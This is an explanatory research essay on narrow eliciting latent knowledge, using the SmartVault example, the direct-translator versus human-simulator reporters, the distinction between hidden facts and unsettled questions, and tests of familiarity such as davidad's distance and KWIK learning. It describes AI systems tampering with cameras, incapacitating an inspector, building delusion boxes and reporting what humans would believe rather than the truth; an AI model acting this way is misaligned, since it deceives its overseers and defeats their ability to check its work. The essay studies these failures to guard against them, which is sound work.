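# Criteria for when human concepts clearly apply in narrow latent-knowledge elicitation

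## Narrow elicitation and the need for a boundary

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot see. Narrow elicitation limits the problem to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer given the facts, such as whether a diamond is still in a locked room. It excludes questions such as whether an alien form of life has moral value, since answering them may take concepts that nobody has yet. This limit makes the problem easier to state and perhaps to solve, but anyone who relies on it needs a way to tell which questions, about which situations, it covers.

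*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out both the problem and the limit. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. Its argument centers on an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault protects a diamond from theft. Its many sensors and actuators can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge how good some of these forecasts look, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage scores well.

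Nothing in this arrangement ensures that a high-scoring plan keeps the diamond safe. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then lets a thief in can produce the same footage as a plan that keeps the thief out. So can a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The search can select such plans without any intent to deceive, because it only ranks footage. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano noted that a fabricated scene can look much better than any future the system could bring about, in which case the search will favour the fabrication.

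More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on them. This is partly because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat every camera, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own guard is in an unstable position. A human inspector who visits the vault is in effect one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

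Christiano and colleagues look to the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, the tampering must figure somewhere in its computation. This is the loose sense in which a predictor "knows" things. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. For example, some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the fact in question, and this tracking helps it achieve a low loss (the error score that training tries to reduce).

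### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

The obvious next step is to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People cannot reliably answer these questions in hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones. They let a weak AI run the vault and label what happened, since its attempts at tampering are crude enough for any viewer to spot. They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

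Two very different reporters fit those labels. Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which probabilities link causes to effects. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator searches the predictor's positions for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. A human simulator instead reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

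In episodes that people can follow, they correctly conclude what happened. Both reporters therefore give the same answers and incur the same loss, so training on the labels doesn't favour either one. If the labellers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. Otherwise, the reporters' answers differ only when the footage is misleading. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two episodes with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both episodes, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

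Researchers still use this pair of terms, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), and later work has clarified the difficulty without removing it. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train on easy questions in the hope of good answers to hard ones, and methods that use no human labels. No technique performed reliably on the paper's three challenges. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how often such training would produce a human simulator.

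The formal set-up of that proof also assumes that every question has an answer, since each question names one variable in a causal model of the environment and the answer states that variable's value. An English question about a real vault is not guaranteed to have an answer, so a theory of narrow elicitation needs criteria for when we can assume that it does.

### The narrow version and the ambitious one

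Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that are "already meaningful to the human" and that have an answer which would be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening". The first condition requires the person asking to have the concept already, without being taught it by the AI. The second requires the concept to fit the situation well enough that someone who understood the events would not hesitate over the answer, though the questioner may have no way to find it out. The scope therefore includes facts that no sensor can reveal but excludes questions that would stay open even if all the facts were known.

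Events with an incomprehensible mechanism can also be within scope. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, Cotra described a robber who uses some complicated new technology to remove the diamond and hack the camera. People might never understand how the robber did it, but they can understand that the diamond is gone, which is all the question requires. Xu stated the condition more abstractly, saying that the state of the world always resolves the answer to a narrow question. He suggested treating this as an empirical claim about diamonds. That caution is useful because logic doesn't guarantee that it will stay clear whether an everyday word applies as the world gets stranger. Another comment in the thread added that ambiguity belongs to particular properties in a given state, not to the state as a whole. A room can be bizarre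 in many respects and still plainly contain no diamond. One therefore always has to classify a question together with a situation.

Ambitious elicitation drops these limits. A model would have to explain concepts that are new to its overseers, or settle cases that their existing concepts leave open. Such cases include the question "How good are the consequences of this action?" and many questions about manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement and decides five years later that making paperclips is a fine way to spend a life. A brilliant marketer selected the advertisement in order to fill the world with paperclips, but the person sees nothing wrong when looking back over the process. Narrow elicitation would not expose the marketer's influence, and Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such cases by other means. They note that earlier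 work on matching an AI's model of the world to a human's often focused on edge cases, which they deliberately leave aside.

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for starting narrow. The first is that known methods already fail on straightforward questions, so the subtle ones can wait. The second, a bolder claim, is that narrow answers may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, those people can later settle the hard questions about what they want. Checking that people are safe should not require rulings on borderline cases either, because by the time it is ambiguous whether humans are alive and healthy, "something has already gone wrong". They say only that this second claim has a good chance of being right. The paperclip advertisement is a difficult case for it, because the victim is alive, well fed and unharmed by any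 plain test.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests training strategies on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder then says what reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. If the builder cannot show that the breaker's scenario is implausible, ARC rejects the strategy. One such scenario is enough, even an unlikely one, because ARC wants methods that work in the worst case. Training on easy questions fails this test because it could produce the human simulator.

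The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy won money if it handled every counterexample on a published list, so the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and paid out $274,000 including honorable mentions. It has since turned to estimating a model's behaviour from its internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a related project, detecting when a model's outputs look good for the wrong reasons, as mostly set aside for now.

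### Three uses of the boundary

How precise the line around narrow questions must be depends on what the line is for, and it has at least three uses.

Within the game, the boundary helps determine whether a proposed failure counts against a method. Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The boundary is needed to decide what counts as "unambiguously" wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair counterexample, but someone replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not. A rough boundary is enough, because the breaker invents the case, can stipulate every fact in it, and can switch to another case if people disagree about how the words apply.

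In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) announcement, Christiano wrote that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", and that he trusted its definitions more for judging counterexamples than as an attempt at a formal account. He thought making them more precise would become important if all the counterexamples involved borderline cases. The contest suggests that researchers were still far from that point in 2022. The bad reporters that defeated the main families of proposals behaved randomly, disguised their own workings or hid information in their answers, and none of these behaviors depends on what "diamond" means.

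Choosing training and test questions requires a sharper boundary between questions that have clear answers and those that don't. People have to sort many questions about episodes whose facts they must infer rather than stipulate. In ARC's sketch of the training code, a person is supposed to ask a question only if they think it has an unambiguous answer. For training, the labeller must also get that answer right. To distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, a test question must have a settled answer that an ordinary viewer of the footage would get wrong and that the tester knows from another source. Without that source, the two reporters again score the same.

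Mistakes at the edge are expensive in this setting, since any systematic error in the labels favours the human simulator. As an illustration, Christiano and colleagues take a data set of a billion examples with no errors at all, which means an error rate of around one in a billion. They suggest a more forgiving penalty. For each answer *A*, the procedure generates an alternative *A′* and sets

loss(*A*) = 1 if *A* is unambiguously worse than *A′*, and 0 otherwise.

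If labellers apply the rule correctly, an honest reporter incurs no loss on a borderline case, whichever way it answers. Labellers can also decline to judge doubtful examples, as long as enough confident ones remain. But the rule makes the boundary part of the loss function, so labellers have to apply it consistently across the whole data set, and any case they wrongly call unambiguous affects what the reporter learns.

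The most demanding use comes during operation, when someone must decide whether to trust an answer. The vault's owner has a forecast video, a reporter's answer that the diamond is there, and a plan awaiting approval. The owner asked because they do not know the facts. The situation is also atypical, because the search considered a great many plans and kept the one that scored best. Suppose that one plan in a million leads to a situation where the reporter's reassuring answer is false or the question no longer makes sense. A search through ten million plans would find about ten such plans, and it would select one if its footage looked good enough.

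Setting a doubtful case aside now has consequences, because the owner still has to run the plan or refuse it. In their practical suggestions, Christiano and colleagues lean towards refusal. They suggest training many reporters in different ways and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They warn that this reasoning no longer holds once training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. A single conservative reporter would provide the same caution by answering yes only when the true answer is yes, and otherwise declining or answering no. Both approaches have a drawback, since refusing every unfamiliar plan also rules out the complicated ones for which the owner wanted an AI.

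In the discussion of Alignment Research Center's announcement, Charlie Steiner raised a worry that applies most strongly to this last use. He did not object to eliciting knowledge for a set of judgements at which people are basically competent, but he worried about assuming such competence for every judgement of interest until something goes wrong. In the builder's game that assumption wastes a round at most, but in a working vault the failure may be a theft that never shows up on camera.

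## Hidden facts versus questions with no settled answer

The vault's owner can fail to get an answer in two ways. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera, the answer is a hidden fact, which nobody can infer from the available observations. If something has happened to the diamond that leaves people unsure what would count as "the same diamond", the owner could learn every detail and still have no answer. This is an unsettled question, and narrow elicitation excludes it. Someone who has only the footage may be unable to tell which case they are facing.

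### Kumar's two problems

Ramana Kumar drew this distinction in December 2021, in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. In his problem 1, which the SmartVault illustrates, the sensors miss part of what is happening, so a person labeling the AI's actions cannot tell a good state of the world from a bad one that looks good. In his problem 2, the state of the world itself does not settle the question, so people would have to deliberate further about what the answer ought to be.

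Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who wrote the original ELK report, all replied, and they did not quite agree. Cotra said that they were setting problem 2 aside, but that an incomprehensible theft still belongs to problem 1 as long as people can understand its outcome. Christiano also thought the distinction was real and that their work concerned problem 1. He located ambiguity in particular properties rather than whole states of the world, and illustrated this with a single state containing a normal room and a crazy room. Questions about the normal room are easy, while questions about the crazy room are hard. He called the example silly because the ordinary and the strange are much more mixed together in reality.

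Mark Xu was the least willing to accept Kumar's division. He suspected that the two problems might be the same phenomenon, and he said that ARC did want to solve some forms of problem 2, such as reporting whether a diamond is present no matter how alien the world becomes. He and Cotra seem to have differed mainly over what counts as problem 2. Xu required that the state of the world always resolve the question, which even a very strange state can do. By "knowing what is really going on" he meant roughly the answer a person would give if the sensors were working as intended. He did not think anyone needed further deliberation to say whether a diamond was there.

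### Verdicts and observations

Another commenter in the Alignment Research Center thread gave most of a formal version. There is a set *S* of possible states of the world, a camera that turns each state into an image, and a human evaluation that marks each state as good or not. People can evaluate states but see only images, so they judge an image by imagining the most likely state behind it. The problem arises because the camera is many-to-one, meaning that different states can produce the same image. The commenter described the camera as "very surjective", but surjective strictly means only that every image comes from some state.

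That commenter's evaluation has only two values, which leaves no room for problem 2. A third value makes room for it. For a question *q*, let

*v*(*s*) = the verdict on *q* in state *s*, which is yes, no or unsettled, and

*c*(*s*) = the observations that state *s* produces.

The answer to *q* is hidden in state *s* if *v*(*s*) is yes or no, but some other possible state produces the same observations and has a different verdict. The question is unsettled in *s* if *v*(*s*) is unsettled. This second definition does not involve *c*, so a better camera cannot settle such a question. It can only help with hidden answers, by separating states that used to look alike. If people agree on a sharper meaning for "the same diamond", they change *v* but not the footage.

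Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for an agent if the agent has no immediate access to it, and knowable if the agent's observations always leave only one value possible. Their example of a latent variable is Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Good evidence can make a latent variable knowable, so a hidden fact must be both latent and not knowable from the observations at hand.

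Friedl and colleagues' framework gives every variable a value, so it cannot currently represent an unsettled question. One could add "unsettled" to the possible values, and a model would then be honest if it gave that answer whenever it thought it the most probable. But someone would still have to say which states of the world count as unsettled. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that developers and AI share one set of variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world.

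Christiano raised a related complication in the Alignment Research Center thread. People judge descriptions in their own model of the world, and the real state is a different kind of thing, so the function *v* assumes a translation from physical states into human descriptions. He thought that most weird states would still have a translation, but that it would leave out details that matter for prediction. The effects of those details would look to people like noise, perhaps very surprising noise. This fits the original report, in which Christiano and colleagues accept a reporter that attributes events beyond human understanding to chance. Missing details don't unsettle a question that doesn't depend on them. A question becomes unsettled when no human description fits the state, or when several fit about equally well and imply different answers.

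Christiano also offered a rough test for when an answer is definitely wrong. If any way of revealing the facts would lead a person to defensibly agree with the AI, its answer probably isn't unambiguously bad. By this test, a question is unsettled when two fair presentations of the same facts would lead people to opposite conclusions, each defensible. Kumar agreed that what people believe can depend on how they came to believe it. He read ARC as postponing that difficulty for as long as possible, because ELK already fails in cases where how people came to their beliefs hardly matters.

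### Three states behind one video

Suppose the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, and three states of the vault could have produced it. The diamond may be untouched. A thief may have replaced it with a glass fake. Or a machine may have replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time, over several years, with other carbon atoms in the same positions. The table adds an open theft, which would have left the pedestal visibly empty. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

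| State of the vault | Probability before the footage | Probability after the footage | Is there a diamond on the pedestal? | Is it the diamond the owner put there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | 0.64 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Glass fake | 0.12 | 0.15 | No | No |
| Atoms replaced one by one | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes | Unsettled |
| Open theft | 0.20 | 0 | No | No |

The footage rules out the open theft. The other three states had a combined probability of 0.80, so dividing each of their probabilities by 0.80 gives the new ones. The answer to whether there is a diamond on the pedestal is yes with probability 0.85 and no with probability 0.15. This doubt comes only from not knowing which state is the actual one, because each state gives a definite answer. The answer to whether it is the owner's diamond is yes with probability 0.80 and no with probability 0.15. In the remaining state,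 which has probability 0.05, neither answer is right.

Further investigation affects the two kinds of doubt differently. Suppose the owner tests the stone on the pedestal and establishes that it is diamond, not glass. Ruling out a fake raises the probability that it is the owner's diamond to about 0.94, but it also raises the probability that the question is unsettled, from 0.05 to about 0.06. If the owner then obtained a complete history of every atom, there would be about a 6% chance that even this would not settle whether the stone is the owner's diamond.

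The third state also supports Christiano's point about properties. In that state, one question has a definite answer and the other has none, even though both are about the same vault with the same history. A third question, whether anything has happened to the diamond, also has a definite answer, since Christiano and colleagues consider it plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to an object whose parts someone has been replacing.

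A reporter that gives only a probability of yes cannot convey all this. When asked whether the stone is the owner's diamond, it could report 0.80 or 0.85, depending on where it puts the unsettled state, and nothing that happened in the vault makes either figure correct. Current tests of elicitation have a similar limitation. Canavan and colleagues point out that the usual data sets contain only items to which the model can give a well-defined answer. They built a data set that mixes solutions to school mathematics problems with normative political claims. An ideal method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low ones and political claims intermediate ones.

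Even a method that achieved this would not separate hidden facts from unsettled questions, because the "impossible tasks" that the data set represents include both questions that are too difficult for the model and questions that are ambiguous, and the desired output for both is a middling score. The vault's owner would want to know which kind of question it was, since an inspection might resolve the difficulty but not the ambiguity. For one of their comparison methods, Canavan and colleagues did use a separate label for the political claims, "indeterminate", which can carry information that a score halfway between true and false loses.

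### Kumar's objection

In the Alignment Research Center thread, Xu claimed that there is no ambiguity about whether a state really contains a diamond, but that there is ambiguity about whether a person could detect the diamond from any set of observations, because it might be a fake, or nanobots might be filtering what the person sees. Kumar didn't think both claims could be true, since "these types of ambiguity are one and the same". Elsewhere in the thread he gave the intuition that beliefs about which world we are in need to make a difference to what we expect to experience, which helps to explain his objection. If no observation could distinguish a diamond from its counterfeit, it is hard to say what a person who believes in the diamond is right about.

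He qualified this by saying that the matter might depend on what "any set of observations" includes, because observing the world means acting on it. The useful observations might require disabling the nanobots first, which people may be unable to do.

Christiano replied that it is easy to construct cases where the diamond has unambiguously stayed in the room, but no sequence of human actions would reveal this. His examples were toy universes in which we know exactly which features give rise to people's beliefs about diamonds and can check whether those features are present. Christiano and colleagues describe a suitable universe in an appendix, though they use it to compare the complexity of a direct translator and a human simulator.

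Suppose the universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Human observers cannot see individual cells, only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block. From patterns in these numbers they have learned to recognise several kinds of object, including one called A, which is made of four live cells and never moves. Each kind of object corresponds to a precise pattern of cells, and a direct translator would look for that pattern in the predictor's model of the grid.

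This is enough to test Kumar's objection. Suppose that an A is a two-by-two square of live cells. A ring of four live cells, one each above, below, left and right of a dead center, is also stable. Neither pattern changes, because every live cell has three live neighbours in the square and two in the ring, and no nearby dead cell has exactly three in either case. If nothing disturbs the pattern, a square or a ring in the same place inside a block will produce the same totals forever. Whether an A is there therefore has a settled answer, but observers who can only watch the totals can never find it.

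Kumar's qualification matters once the observers can act. A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, could leave different debris after hitting a ring than after hitting a square, and the difference might show up in the totals. An observer who could launch a glider at the object might find out which it was. But if the observers are themselves patterns on the grid, possibly none of them can do this. If "any observation" means any test someone outside the universe could perform, then Kumar is right that a real difference must be detectable, because two states with different verdicts have to differ somewhere. Xu was talking about what a person could detect, and a settled fact can be permanently undetectable in that sense.

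A question can also lack a settled answer even when no relevant observation is missing. If the owner watches the machine replace every atom of the diamond and keeps a full log, people can still disagree about whether it is the same diamond.

Part of the objection still holds. The example works because it stipulates that "A" means the square. If the observers had seen rings as often as squares and had always called both "A", a ring would not be a counterfeit. The word would cover both patterns, or it would be unclear which it covered. Which patterns the word covers depends on how the observers have used it, and inspecting the four cells would not reveal that.

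Charlie Steiner made a similar point in the Alignment Research Center thread about "the same diamond". He warned against assuming that the sameness is "out there in the diamond", especially if something is optimising for cases where the details of people's own model matter. The verdict *v* therefore depends on people's concepts as well as on the state of the vault. The designer of a toy universe can fix both, but people describe a real vault using concepts that nobody designed for the cases a powerful search might find.

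### What the question itself must be like

The original report by Christiano and colleagues comes closest to providing a checklist. It describes seven features of a case that together would strongly suggest that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. Four concern the model. The other three concern the question, and they help identify clear cases even when no model is involved. The report does not present the features as necessary conditions, so a question that lacks one may still have a definite answer.

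Christiano and colleagues require the question to be unambiguously about something in the real world, which they call *Z*. Its interpretation must be straightforward in the case at hand and in all the relevant training examples. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" normally meets these conditions. Questions about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, may not. Suppose ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, and people who believe in miasma ask whether it was present. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively like the answer to be yes, because something real does cause such clusters of illness and "miasma" is these people's word for it. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the answer should be no. But they would not count a wrong answer about miasma against a method, because the concept is too loosely defined to support definite statements. They regard deciding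 what the reporter ought to say as a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

The two answers being compared must also be very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them must be large relative to both the uncertainty about the quantity and the ambiguity in its definition. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room when four are inside and a fifth is standing in the doorway. Nothing settles whether the answer is four or five, but forty is wrong whether or not the fifth person counts, and a reporter that gives that answer has failed. Labeling the question "unsettled" would hide this, so it is more informative to list the defensible answers in a given state. A yes-or-no question has one defensible answer in a clear case and two when it is unsettled.

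Finally, *Z* must have observable effects that people approximately understand, even if other things they don't understand also affect what they observe. This gives Kumar part of what he wanted, because it rules out a supposed fact that never made any difference to anyone's experience. But the requirement is about *Z*'s effects in general, which need not reveal *Z* on every occasion. Diamonds reflect light, scratch glass and stay where people leave them, and people know roughly how such facts show up on camera. The word "diamond" is just as clear even if a perfect fake defeats these signs one night.

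### A questioner who lacks the concept

A person can also fail to get an answer because they don't know enough to ask the question. One commenter in the Alignment Research Center thread suggested studying ELK with AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do. Christiano thought it a good model for many parts of the problem. One could train a system both to play and to answer questions about positions, using human answers as labels. But he added that if a person knows nothing about Go, AlphaZero may have no latent knowledge that is meaningful to them, and in that case ELK isn't required to do anything. He wanted to study people who understand the game well enough to ask hard questions, ideally using many connected concepts.

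In Go, this difficulty can arise without the other two, because every stone is visible and the rules and the position settle the answer. A strong player might ask whether a group of stones is alive, meaning that the opponent cannot capture it even with the best play. A beginner sees the same stones but cannot ask the question, because they do not yet know what "alive" means in Go. Whether a case is within the scope of narrow elicitation therefore depends on who is asking, as well as on the question and the situation.

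The strong player may not know the answer either. Every relevant fact is in plain view, but working out the answer could take far more calculation than a person can manage. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a drone streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone's AI but cannot interpret the points, and so knows much less about the shape and distance of nearby objects. The earlier definition is therefore too narrow for practical use, because it calls an answer hidden only if another possible state would produce the same observations. It should also count answers that follow from the observations by reasoning that people cannot carry out. Christiano noted that a great deal of computation would answer many questions about Go, and that he worried most about cases where this was not possible.

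## Testing whether the situation is familiar

A natural way to find clear cases is to ask whether the situation is familiar, since people learn most words from ordinary examples. Someone who has seen diamonds in display cases should be able to say whether one is on the pedestal, once they know the facts. But "familiar" has at least three meanings, and a situation can be familiar in one sense but not another.

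### Three meanings of familiar

A situation may be familiar in the sense that it is close to the reporter's training data. This helps predict whether the reporter will keep behaving as it did in training, and experiments that train on easy cases and test on hard ones mostly vary this kind of familiarity. Engineers can check it by comparing a new input with the training set, running an anomaly detector, or seeing whether several models trained on the same data disagree. But these checks relate the input to a data set, which may have little to do with whether a human concept applies. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs. People know that wild cats are cats, but nothing in the training set implies it. Closeness also depends on how one measures it. In another example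 from the talk, a classifier correctly labelled an image a panda with 57% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers changed the image very slightly.

A situation is familiar if people have met cases like it and have an established way of describing them. They then probably agree on how to use the relevant word, which one can check by asking them or by looking at what they have said about such cases before. Whether a situation is familiar depends on whose experience counts, since a jeweller has handled stones that most vault owners have never heard of. It also depends on what those people experienced, because a person may have seen many perfect fakes without knowing it.

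Finally, a situation may be ordinary in the respects that matter to the concept, even if it is odd in other ways. Whether a diamond is on a pedestal depends on the stone and the pedestal, and hardly at all on what kind of machine guards the building. Narrow elicitation needs this kind of familiarity, which is the hardest to check. One can change a single feature of a situation, keep the rest fixed, and ask people whether their verdict would change, but this works only for features that somebody has thought of.

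A test that uses either of the easier meanings can exclude too much. If it rejects every strange world, it will drop the diamond question in the circumstances for which Xu wanted an answer. Xu explained in the Alignment Research Center thread that the world might become strange much faster than people could learn to understand it. He hoped to use the clear answers to narrow questions to give AI systems an incentive to keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while those people deliberated.

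The test can also count too many situations as familiar, because people judge familiarity from what they can see. The glass fake and the diamond with replaced atoms look as ordinary on camera as the untouched diamond, so both pass. Someone may also have deliberately made a situation look familiar. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical army that disguises its tanks after learning that the other side is using a classifier to recognise them.

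### The mirror-image dog and the mirror-image diamond

Even a good measure of physical similarity may not solve these problems. Suppose a robotic surgeon can rebuild an object as its mirror image, atom by atom. If it does this to the diamond in the vault, the result is still a diamond. Diamond's crystal lattice has mirror symmetry, so its reflection is the same lattice, and the owner loses nothing that people value in a diamond.

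If the surgeon did the same to a pet dog, the dog would look healthy and every organ would work. But many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things on Earth almost always use the same form of each. The mirrored dog's enzymes would have the wrong shape for the proteins and most of the sugars in its food, so it would starve. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would not know why, and an autopsy would show apparently normal organs.

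Moving or rotating the dog does not harm it, so a reporter should still answer questions about its health after it crosses the room. Reflection is as simple a geometric operation as rotation, and it also preserves the distance between every pair of atoms. Under a similarity measure that compares only those distances, the diamond and the dog are each identical to their mirror images. That is correct for judging whether the diamond is present, but badly wrong for judging whether the dog is healthy.

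A designer could have the reporter refuse every question about a mirrored object. This would protect the dog, but the reporter would also refuse needlessly to answer about the diamond, and the rule would help only with a danger the designer already knew about. To tell which changes are harmless, a reporter needs information that it can't get from geometry about what "healthy" and "diamond" mean to people.

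### A distance between human and machine states

The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a more sophisticated measure in the Alignment Research Center thread. It compares what two models predict, so it does not require their states to have the same form. Let *h* be a state in the human's model of the world and *m* a state in the machine's. Each model takes a state and an action and forecasts the next observation *o* and the next state, *h′* or *m′*. The distance is

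*d*(*h*, *m*) = the largest value of | E[*U*(*o*, *h′*)] − E[*U*(*o*, *m′*)] |,

over every action and every permitted test *U*. The two averages, written E, use the human's forecast and the machine's forecast respectively. A test gives each outcome a number. It is permitted only if the numbers it gives two outcomes differ by no more than the outcomes themselves do, either in what one observes or in the distance between the states that follow. The definition therefore refers to itself: two states are close if every action leads to similar observations and then to states that are again close. For discrete observations, davidad thought this might be equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses actions and tries to make the two models' predictions come apart.

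With such a distance, one could estimate how good a machine state is by averaging the values of human states, giving nearby ones more weight. A machine state far from every human state would get a warning flag or a penalty. The distance would thus serve as a familiarity test, measuring how far a situation lies from anything in the human's model.

Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose the AI disconnects the vault's camera and controls from the room and connects them to a box that simulates the human's model, starting from a state *h* in which the diamond is safe, and sends the simulated observations to the camera. Whatever action anyone takes, the machine correctly predicts that the camera will show what the human's model forecasts from *h*. The next state is again a box simulating the human's model, so the same holds for every later action. Every difference in the formula is zero,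 so the distance is also zero and the test gives the tampered state the best possible score.

davidad defended the proposal in several ways. A machine model that makes the same forecasts from both states behaves just like one that takes them to be the same state of the world, so at that point it may have no latent knowledge to elicit. Nor would a reward based on observations give the AI any reason to seek out the tampered state, which is presumably hard to reach. Real threats to the box could also upset its forecasts, so the machine should expect to predict less well there.

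Christiano answered that the AI knows about the tampering because the AI caused it, and had to reason about how the tampering would work to predict the result. On incentives, he pointed out that real success gets more difficult as people set harder tasks, while building the box stays about as difficult as before. At some point the box becomes the easier way to get good footage.

Taylor and colleagues discuss a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. They suggest learning a compact summary of each state that helps to predict future observations, then scoring states by how close their summaries are to that of a state with a real sandwich. A printed picture of a sandwich would probably fail, because moving the camera would expose it. A counterexample to the proposal is a "delusion box", which replaces the system's sensors with a virtual world. It would pass, because no later observation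 would reveal it.

Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the moment before the system enters the box. At that point it could still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so the summary of that moment should be far from the summary of a real sandwich. If summaries can change only slowly, the state inside the box must be far away too. For example, with invented numbers, if the earlier state is 10 units from the goal and a summary can move at most 1 unit per step, the state inside the box one step later is at least 9 units from the goal. Christiano doubted that this would work in the worst case, though he was not at all confident. An AI might tamper in ways people don't understand, starting from many different states, and the state before the tampering might look as innocent as the one after it. He thought the idea worked only if the AI could abort its plan at the last minute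 and demonstrate the hack.

### Answering only where the hypotheses agree

Another approach, which needs no measure of similarity, considers every rule that fits the labelled cases and answers a new question only if all those rules agree. Taylor and colleagues use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the general problem of getting a system to detect when its training data leave the answer open. They illustrate it with a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet tanks in the training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better system would have detected that "Soviet" and "bright" fitted the labels equally well, and would have requested a label for a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

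*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gave this kind of caution a precise form, often called KWIK learning. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is assumed to be true. An adversary picks the cases. For each case, the learner must either give an answer within a set margin of the truth or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the correct label, possibly with noise. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of times the learner can say "I don't know" is also limited.

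With finitely many hypotheses and no noise, the learner answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the label and removes the hypotheses that predicted it incorrectly. Each refusal removes at least one hypothesis, so *N* hypotheses allow at most *N* − 1 refusals.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who either of them is. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

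The bar also shows that whether a case is settled may have little to do with how closely it resembles earlier cases. Suppose a fight breaks out when only Ann and Bob are there. One of them must be the instigator, and neither can be the peacemaker. So Carol and Dan will not fight if they are the only two there, although neither was in the first group. A group of Ann, Bob and Carol differs from the first by only one person, but the outcome is open because Carol might be the peacemaker.

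In the SmartVault case, the hypotheses would be possible reporters. A learner that kept both the direct translator and the human simulator would decline to answer wherever they disagreed, as a conservative reporter should. The KWIK procedure then requires a correct label, but the owner may have no way to supply one, and none exists if the question is unsettled. Labeling the case from the footage would eliminate the direct translator and keep the human simulator.

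The method also depends heavily on which hypotheses it starts with. If the set contained every conceivable rule, at least two of them would disagree about any new case, and the learner could only repeat the labels it had already seen. If the set leaves out something important, the learner can be confidently wrong. For example, if the designer had never heard of molecular handedness, none of the rules would mention it, and the learner would call the mirrored dog healthy. A designer who knew about handedness might include some rules on which reflection harms a dog and others on which it doesn't, and the learner would then decline to say whether the mirrored dog was healthy.

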